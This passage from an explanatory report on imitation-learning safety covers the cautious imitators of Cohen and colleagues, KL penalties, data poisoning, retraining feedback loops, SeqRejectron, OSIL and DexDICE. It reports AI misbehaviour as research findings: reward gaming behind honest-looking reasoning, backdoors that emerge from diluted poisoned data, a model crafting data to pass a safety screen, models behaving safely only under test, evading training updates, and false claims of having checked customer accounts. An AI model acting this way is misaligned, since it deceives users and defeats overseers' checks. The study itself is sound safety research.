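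To keep the added risk to one in a million, the distance has to be that small. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the distance is at most the fraction of runs with at least one disagreement. Showing that this fraction is below one in a million would take about 3 million held-out drives without a disagreement, by the rule given in the section on testing for runs without a failure. The argument from closeness is therefore reassuring about common events but provides little evidence about rare disasters.

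### Asking when the demonstrator's choice is uncertain

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, obtain a much stronger kind of guarantee by letting the imitator ask for help. It keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it sees more of the demonstrator's choices. At each decision, it does the following:

1. Keep every model that is still plausible. A setting, α, determines how improbable a model can become before the imitator ignores it.
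2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives to it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. Use the remaining probability to hand the decision to the demonstrator.

Suppose two models of the commuter are still plausible at a junction.

| | Turn left | Turn right | Stop in the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
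| Lowest | 60% | 30% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 90 percent, so the imitator asks the commuter the other 10 percent of the time. It never stops in the road on its own, because one plausible model gives that zero probability. If the models agreed completely, it would never ask.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own. If θ is the chance of asking, it follows that

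imitator's probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × demonstrator's probability of that action

This limit caps the system's risk at a multiple of the demonstrator's, so anything the demonstrator would never do stays impossible. If θ is 1 percent at each of 100 decisions, any sequence of actions is at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. A disaster that has a one in a million chance under the demonstrator would then have a chance below three in a million.

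Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator and learns in a single run that never restarts. Earlier guarantees assumed separate runs, which for a driving system would mean starting again with a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, and that the chance of the imitator asking the demonstrator for help tends to zero over time.

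An imaginary travel agency illustrates the method. An employee picks a kind of restaurant for each of three demanding clients, according to four yes-or-no features such as vegetarian options. Clients quit if the pattern of recommendations clearly departs from what they like. The imitator had to distinguish among about half a million possible employees. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked 487 questions on average, and no client quit. Most steps brought no client request, so this was about one question for every 25 requests.

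Ordinary offline imitation learning can't provide this guarantee, which requires someone to be available to answer for as long as the system runs. The next section covers policies that stop instead of asking. The guarantee also requires the list of models to include the true demonstrator. In theory, the list can contain every program that runs within a certain time, but nobody could compare them all in practice. For a neural network, a developer would have to approximate the list, for example with several separately trained networks, and the proof would no longer apply.

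### Adding reinforcement learning to an imitator

Developers often train a language model by imitation first and then improve it with reinforcement learning. To keep the improved model close to the imitator, they subtract a penalty from its reward:

reward − β × average of log[policy's probability of the run / imitator's probability of the run]

The average over the new policy's own runs is called the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The new policy incurs a large penalty if it regularly produces a run that the imitator would almost never produce.

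Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell doubt that this would restrain a very capable system. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), they argue that an imitator is a poor substitute for the demonstrator in unfamiliar situations. The demonstrator might be certain never to do something, but an imitator that has seen no similar case must assign some probability to many kinds of behavior, including simple and harmful ones.

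The penalty can become very weak. Suppose that, after some unprecedented event, the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the demonstrator would now do whatever produces the highest score. A policy that acts this way for the rest of the run diverges from the imitator by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, in total, which is about 0.0007 per decision over 10,000 decisions. Its divergence from the real demonstrator, who would never act this way, would be infinite. Maximizing reward also favors bringing about the unprecedented event.

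Cohen and his coauthors say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, although they found signs of the same tendency when they trained a language model. They propose instead measuring divergence from a cautious imitator, like the one that asks questions. That imitator would assign low probabilities to behavior the demonstrator might never have chosen, so such behavior would incur a large penalty.

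Current models already show a more ordinary weakness in the penalty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated earlier experiments on reward gaming with open models. Models trained with the penalty still learned to game their tests, while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty did reduce broader misbehavior, but it also made the gaming harder to detect by reading the reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the penalty pulls the text toward what the imitator would have written, and honest-looking reasoning departs little from that.

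### Inspecting the data before training

A developer who trains on fixed data has all of it before training starts. They can search it, read samples and remove what they don't want. If the finished policy has a fault, they can look for the cause, delete the suspect recordings and retrain on the rest. A reinforcement learner's data is harder to correct this way. The developer can store every rollout, but each depends on earlier policies, so removing an early mistake would change the rollouts that came after it.

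However, reading a sample can miss harmful records. If a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds nothing harmful, the true share of harmful records is probably below 0.1 percent. A dataset of a million could still contain up to 1,000 of them, about as many as Taylor and colleagues used to teach reward gaming. Their examples were not mixed with ordinary data, though, and a thousand bad records among a million good ones might have little effect.

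Adding clean data doesn't reliably reduce the harm from poisoned data, though. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. The share of bad records is therefore an unreliable measure of the danger.

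Automatically screening every record avoids the sampling problem, but harmful data can still be hard to recognize. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had the language model Claude write training data for a small research model, giving it repeated attempts to get the data past a safety screen. Claude eventually produced data that passed the screen and still made the small model misbehave. This was a deliberate attack. A developer whose recordings come from employees or hospital archives faces a much milder threat than one who collects text from strangers.

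Data can also carry unwanted traits that no attacker put there. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even though researchers had removed every case where the teacher acted on them. In other experiments, the teacher's preference for a subject passed to the student even after researchers filtered the data for signs of that preference. The trait may lie in small regularities across many records, each of which looks harmless on its own.

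Inspection therefore works best for faults that a reader can recognize in a single record, such as a program that edits its own tests. For other faults, a developer has to rely on knowing where the data came from. As a precaution, the developer can train a second policy without the recordings from a doubtful source and compare how the two policies behave. If the source is another language model, the developer should test that model for unwanted aims before copying its answers, because the answers alone may not reveal them.

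### A learner that does not act

A reinforcement learner influences its own training because it learns only from what it tries, so its present habits help determine which habits training can later strengthen or weaken. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behavior, and which motives behind it, training can reward or penalize. A model that never tries an honest approach to a task can't earn a reward for honesty on that task. In the extreme case, a model that understood its situation could avoid the actions that would lead training to change it.

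A learner with a fixed dataset can't influence what data it is trained on. If it is learning to drive, each update uses the same recorded drives, whatever the partly trained policy would do on the road. A policy with an unwanted aim therefore can't preserve that aim by steering training away from the situations that would expose it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* helps explain why this is valuable. In that model, a pattern of thought becomes more common if it leads to behavior that causes training to select it. During a single round of behavior cloning, the policy's behavior doesn't affect what training selects.

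The protection applies only while the dataset stays fixed. Companies often deploy a policy, record what happens and train the next version on the logs. Cohen and colleagues (2021) warn that the usual split between training and deployment makes less sense once a learner's outputs affect the situations it faces later. With repeated retraining, the outputs also become the training data.

Suppose a customer-service model claims to have checked the customer's account without doing so in 2 percent of its replies. Customers can't tell, and they like a confident answer, so they approve of 90 percent of these replies and 60 percent of the others. The company keeps the approved conversations and trains the next version on them by behavior cloning. The ratio of false claims to other replies then grows by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, in every round:

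| Rounds of retraining | Replies with a false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 15 | 90% |

The rule for choosing which conversations to keep acts as a reward function, even though nobody has written one and every round is ordinary imitation of a fixed dataset. The model ends up pleasing its graders as surely as if the company had used reinforcement learning.

If the company kept all conversations, the share of false claims would stay at about 2 percent on average. Even then, some selection can happen by accident. Dissatisfied customers leave and stop appearing in the logs. A car that crashes stops sending recordings, while one that takes the same risks without crashing keeps adding to the dataset. Text from the web has a similar bias, because people post the model outputs they like.

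Keeping the original demonstrations in the mixture limits the growth. While false claims are rare, their share changes in each round by a factor of about

r × s

where r is the ratio of the approval rates (1.5 in the example) and s is the share of the new training data that comes from approved logs. The original demonstrations, which contain no false claims, make up the rest. False claims die out if s is below 1/r, or two thirds here. With half the data from logs, their share falls from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent after five rounds. The company seldom knows r, because it would have to identify the false claims to measure it. It can instead check a random sample of replies in each round, including those that customers rejected, and see whether any unwanted behavior is becoming more common.

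Training only on logs in which a person made the decisions preserves more of the original argument. The model can still influence those logs indirectly, because customers and colleagues may change their behavior after dealing with it, but the next version no longer learns directly from the model's own decisions.

### Human faults and the pressure to go further

Even clean, fixed and honest recordings of people include human faults. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that a system trained to imitate people may acquire human tendencies such as self-preservation and deception. One person's dishonesty usually does limited harm because that person's abilities are limited and other people can respond. The same trait would be much more dangerous in a system that thinks faster than anyone and runs in thousands of copies. Bengio and colleagues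 propose building systems that explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people.

A developer can reduce inherited faults by choosing demonstrators carefully, but this is easier for a narrow task than for a general one. A company can select 50 careful drivers and record only their driving. A language model needs so much text that its developers can't know the character of everyone who wrote it. The model learns from descriptions of bad behavior in novels and news reports as well as from examples of it.

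Commercial pressure is probably a greater threat to the safety case than any of these faults. An imitator aims at the demonstrator's level, but many buyers want a system that does better. Developers of language models therefore routinely add reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, and Generalist added it for its robot model GEN-1. The policy is then graded again and starts to influence its own training data. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models, including in games unrelated to safety.

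Reward gaming learned during reinforcement learning can be hard to detect and undo. In four test environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the shortcuts became more common. Some shortcuts were passed on through further training or became harder to remove, so later imitation of good examples may not restore the original policy.

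Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a system's aims worse, however. The effect of adding a grader depends heavily on what the grader rewards. In another study, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of measures of good behavior, including in areas outside the training. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure, although a model could also score well on such measures by working out what they reward. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing a model at several points during reinforcement learning instead of waiting until training ends. A developer who started with imitation can run the same audit on the cloned policy first, as a baseline for judging what the later training changed.

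## Teaching a policy when to stop and what to avoid

A policy cloned from careful, honest demonstrators can still do harm in a situation that none of them recorded. Its network assigns the possible actions probabilities that add up to 100 percent for any input, so a car trained on summer drives will still steer and brake the first time it snows. These probabilities do not reliably warn that a situation is unfamiliar, because a network can give 99 percent to one action when it sees an image unlike any in its training data.

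More summer drives don't solve this, because many policies can match the recordings perfectly and still choose differently on snow, and the recordings don't show which choice the commuter would make. The cautious imitator in the previous section asks the demonstrator in such cases. A developer with only fixed data can instead compare several policies that fit the data and have the car stop where they disagree.

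### Selective imitation

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, develop this idea for a policy that moves from one environment to another. Their learner has two kinds of data:

- demonstrations from the original environment, with situations and actions;
- recordings of the same demonstrator in the new environment, with situations but no actions.

Dashcam footage is an example of the second kind. It shows what good drivers saw in another city, but not how they moved the wheel. The two environments have the same possible situations, actions and scores, but an action can have different results in each.

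The learner must produce a policy and a rule for when to stop it. Goel and colleagues set two requirements:

- **Completeness:** in the original environment, the policy stops in at most a small fraction ε of runs.
- **Soundness:** in the new environment, the policy's regret up to the moment it stops is at most ε.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A car that never leaves the driveway is sound, and a car that never stops is complete.

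### How SeqRejectron works

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, is simplest when the demonstrator is deterministic:

1. Keep every policy in the policy class that matches all the recorded actions.
2. Pick any one of these to control the car. This is the base policy.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to pick a few of the others as validators.
4. Run the base policy, and stop before the first decision at which any validator would choose a different action.

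If the policy class contains the commuter's own policy, step 1 keeps it. As long as the base policy agrees with the commuter's, the two drives are identical and there is no regret. Regret can arise only if the base policy departs from the commuter's before any validator disagrees with the base policy. Making every remaining policy a validator would prevent this, but the car would then stop at almost anything new, including harmless things on summer mornings. Step 3 is therefore to find a small group of validators that seldom stops the car too late.

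Suppose three policies match all the summer recordings. Policy A always drives at 50 km/h on the main road. Policy B differs only in slowing to 30 on a white surface, and policy C only in slowing to 40 in the dark. The developer makes A the base policy and has four winter recordings without wheel or pedal positions. The table shows the decision at which B and C would each first differ from A.

| Winter morning | B differs from A | C differs from A |
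|---|---|---|
| Daylight, snow near the office | 9,000 | never |
| Dark, no snow | never | 1 |
| Dark, snow near the office | 9,000 | 1 |
| Daylight, no snow | never | never |

The developer doesn't know which policy the commuter follows. If B is the only validator and the commuter follows C, the car stops too late on both dark mornings. If C is the only validator and the commuter follows B, the car stops too late only on the first morning, because on the third it has already stopped in the dark. C is therefore the better single validator, and using both prevents every late stop. The winter recordings made this comparison possible even though they don't show what the commuter did.

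The example also shows that caution can keep the car from driving when it could. With C as a validator, the car refuses to set off on the two dark mornings. If the commuter follows A, both refusals are unnecessary.

### How many validators and recordings

SeqRejectron needs at most 1/ρ validators, rounded up, to keep the expected share of late stops on the new recordings below ρ, however many policies fit the data. For a limit of 25 percent, it needs at most four, although one was enough in the example.

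The proof starts with K validators and one rival policy drawn at random from the same pool. On any recording, each of these K + 1 policies has the same chance of being the first to differ from the base policy, so the rival differs before all K validators with a probability of at most 1/(K + 1). A standard result from game theory shows that some random way of choosing K validators keeps the probability within this limit for every possible rival. SeqRejectron draws several such groups and combines them to limit the effect of one unlucky draw.

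With n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate in the original environment and the regret in the new one, as a share of the highest possible loss R, are both at most

6 × √(6k × ln|Π| / n)

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and k is log₂(5/δ) rounded up, where δ is the chance the guarantee fails. As in Foster and colleagues' formula for behavior cloning, the horizon matters only through R and the size of the policy class. Applying an older method separately to each decision would multiply the number of recordings needed by H².

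Because of the square root, the guarantee requires a lot of data. For the earlier task with 50 situations and 4 actions, a limit of 10 percent at 95 percent confidence requires about 10 million recordings from each environment. If the environment doesn't change, behavior cloning needs about 5,800 demonstrations for the same limit on regret. The constants are probably far larger than necessary, but Goel and colleagues show that no method can avoid the square root in general, even for a task with a single decision.

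If the demonstrator's choices vary at random, one disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between the policies' probabilities along the run and stops when the total exceeds a set limit. In this version, halving the error can take 16 times as many demonstrations. Another version allows for a policy class that doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy. Its error includes a term that grows with the square root of the best policy's chance of departing from the demonstrator during a run, so a 1 percent chance adds about 10 percent, ignoring constant factors.

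### Tests in five changed environments

Goel and colleagues trained each base policy on 30 demonstrations and then changed the environment. They made a pendulum 40 percent heavier, cut a two-legged walker's motor torque to 40 percent and switched three Atari games to harder modes. Checking every possible policy was impractical, so they trained a pool of networks and usually chose three as validators. When the policy stopped, an expert that could handle both environments took over.

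The budget was set so that the policy stopped in at most 5 of 100 fresh runs in the original environment. A developer who can't run the policy could set the budget with held-out demonstrations instead. The middle column shows the share of the gap between the base policy and the expert that the handover closed.

| Environment | Gap closed after the change | Runs stopped in the original environment |
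|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 51% | 1.6% |

These figures show that the rule can detect a change, but they don't show that the policy does much useful work afterward. A system could close the whole gap by recognizing the heavier pendulum and calling the expert immediately. In that task, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the base policy in 96 percent of runs.

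Selecting validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum, where it left 0.2 percent of the gap open, compared with 27 percent for the same number of validators picked at random. In the other four environments, random validators did about as well, and so did stopping when enough of the whole pool disagreed. Whether the networks could disagree at all mattered more. On the walker, ordinary clones of the base policy closed only 16 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for networks trained to match the demonstrations but differ from the base policy on the new recordings.

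The rule can also miss dangerous situations that resemble the training data. After the walker was shoved once at the start of a run, its later situations resembled that data, and the handover did not narrow the gap.

### Stopping has to be safe

SeqRejectron needs recordings from the new environment, which may not exist before the policy is first used there. For a driving policy that will be used in snow, for example, someone must first film a drive through snow. The developer must also know roughly what will change, because footage of snow can't be used to test how the validators behave in a flood.

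The guarantee doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the new environment. There is a limit if the demonstrator meets mostly the same situations in both environments, but after a large change the policy may stop in nearly every run.

The definition of soundness also counts only losses before the stop, so a helicopter that switches off its engine at 100 meters would have no regret by this measure. A car can't safely stop in the fast lane, and pulling over on a snowy road takes some of the skill that the policy lacks. A ventilator can't stop unless a nurse is ready to take over.

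Goel and colleagues also analyze the whole run, including the part after an expert takes over, but they assume the expert can do this at any moment and without penalty. A commuter who needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel misses 50 decisions. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late led to a worse score than never handing over. Stopping is therefore most useful where waiting is harmless, as with a robot that stacks crates, or where a slow and simple fallback exists.

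### Learning from examples of what to avoid

Stopping protects against unfamiliar situations, but not against dangerous behavior in the demonstrations. A fleet's recordings may contain many drivers running red lights, and behavior cloning will copy them along with everything else. Training the policy to do the opposite of a bad trip doesn't work, because a driver who runs one red light still steers sensibly the rest of the way. The learner has to work out which decisions made the trip bad.

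Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, address this with a small set of bad runs and a large set of mixed ones. The bad runs perform the task well but break safety rules by a wide margin. The mixed runs also perform well, with anything from few to many violations. No run has reward or safety labels for individual decisions. OSIL trains three networks together:

1. A cost model gives each decision a cost between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total for a bad run above the total for a mixed run. Ordinary steering occurs in both kinds of run, so a high cost for it does little to separate them.
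2. A second network, Q, predicts the total cost from a given situation onward if the policy stays in control.
3. The policy minimizes log loss on the mixed runs + α × average of Q at the start of a run.

The weight α rises when the policy's opening actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones. The policy therefore imitates the mixed runs except where that would lead to behavior typical of the bad runs.

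Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks from DSRL, a public collection of datasets for safe offline learning. In three tasks a robot had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three it had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They used 50 bad runs per task and compared OSIL with cloning the mixed runs and with three methods that also use bad examples. Averaged over the tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best alternative, and its reward was competitive. The ratio depends on their scale, where zero is the cost of a reference policy trained with true rewards and costs, so a policy that scores zero can still commit violations. OSIL's cost was close to the reference policy's.

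SafeDICE, an earlier method for learning from bad examples, was about as unsafe as plain cloning on most tasks. It assumes that every mixed run is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, which was not true of this data.

The results depend on the bad examples. In one navigation task, safety got worse as the researchers reduced the number of bad runs from 50 to 5, but OSIL still outperformed the other methods, as it did when a fifth of the bad runs were mislabeled. When the bad runs were both unsafe and poor at the task, no method learned a safe policy in either of the two tasks tested. A robot can fail in many ways, such as standing still or circling, and a few examples don't cover them all. Burnwal and colleagues warn that a policy may not learn to avoid a dangerous behavior that is missing from the bad examples.

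Examples of unsafe driving are easy to produce in a simulator. Without one, traffic cameras and fleet logs can supply speeding and near misses, but recordings of the worst accidents are rare, and staging more would be dangerous. The people who label runs as bad also pass on their own biases about what counts as unsafe.

### Staying within what safe demonstrators did

A developer can avoid the need for labeled bad examples by treating everything outside a set of safe demonstrations as forbidden. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, combine three sets of recordings: runs that are safe but may be slow, runs that are fast but may be unsafe, and a larger unlabeled set that shows what follows each action. Let d(s, a) be how often a policy reaches situation s and takes action a there. The objective is

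minimize the KL divergence of d_policy from d_fast, with d_policy(s, a) = 0 wherever d_safe(s, a) = 0

Suppose a cautious driver usually drives at 40 on a straight but sometimes at 50, and never overtakes on a bend. A hurried driver always drives at 50 on the straight and often overtakes on the bend. The ideal policy always drives at 50 on the straight and never overtakes on the bend. A method that tries to match how often the cautious driver takes each action, as a version of DemoDICE does, would also copy the slow driving.

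DexDICE trains one classifier to recognize safe decisions and another to recognize fast ones. It sets the boundary of the safe region to exclude about 1 percent of the recorded safe decisions. It then clones the unlabeled data, giving more weight to decisions inside the region that lead toward the fast driver's behavior. The safe and fast drivers' behavior must overlap enough to contain a complete run.

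Seo and colleagues compared DexDICE with nine alternatives on 38 simulated tasks, using ten safe and ten fast runs for each. They used the same setting for the limit of the safe region in every task. The table gives average reward, then average cost, for four of the methods, with a permitted cost limit of 1. TraC is an offline reinforcement learning method that had to use estimated rewards and costs in this comparison.

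| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive (driving) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the fast runs | 0.46; 1.99 | 0.57; 1.47 | 0.76; 1.68 | 5 of 38 |
| DemoDICE, matched to the safe runs | 0.27; 0.68 | 0.46; 1.02 | 0.33; 0.28 | 32 of 38 |
| TraC | 0.19; 0.86 | 0.35; 0.53 | 0.23; 0.04 | 29 of 38 |
| DexDICE | 0.37; 0.71 | 0.59; 0.63 | 0.50; 0.69 | 31 of 38 |

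DexDICE stayed within the limit about as often as the DemoDICE version but earned more reward. In a separate comparison on the same 38 tasks, SafeDICE, which learns from bad examples, broke the limit on 20. Seo and colleagues attribute this to kinds of unsafe behavior that its examples didn't cover. Forbidding whatever safe drivers never did leaves fewer such gaps, but it also rules out harmless actions that nobody recorded. Seo and colleagues did not test OSIL, so we don't know which of the two newer methods is better.

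Another experiment used recordings of a person steering a wheeled robot around two obstacles. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, in about 17 seconds, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from only the safe runs took 36 seconds and succeeded eight times. Ten trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, for the reasons given in the section on testing.

### Low average cost and rare disasters

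Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal DexDICE policy has no chance of entering the unsafe region if the classifier is accurate enough and the safe runs contain no unsafe decisions. The guarantee doesn't cover the trained policy, which gives every action at least a small probability. Replacing each action with the nearest one in the safe region reduces the problem, but in some situations there may be no safe action. The benchmark's "safe" runs also don't meet the proof's assumption, because they only had to keep their total cost below a threshold.

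The trained policies had to meet a similar standard, an average cost within the limit. Suppose each unsafe decision adds 1 point to the cost and the limit is 40 points per run. A policy that makes 30 unsafe decisions in every run would pass, and so would one that makes none in 99 runs and 3,000 in the hundredth, because both average 30 points per run.

Burnwal and colleagues also report the average cost of the worst 20 percent of runs. In the second case that would be 150 points, well over the limit. But this measure only includes disasters that happen during the test. Both groups tested each trained policy over 50 runs, and a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 95 percent chance of not appearing in 50.

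OSIL's training can also understate how bad a disaster is. The method learns that bad runs are worse than mixed ones, but not by how much, and its cost model can't give any single decision a cost above 1. A fatal collision that ends the run may therefore count for less than a long stretch of speeding. Developers should block any outcome they know must never happen with a separate rule or device, such as an emergency brake, and test that safeguard on its own.
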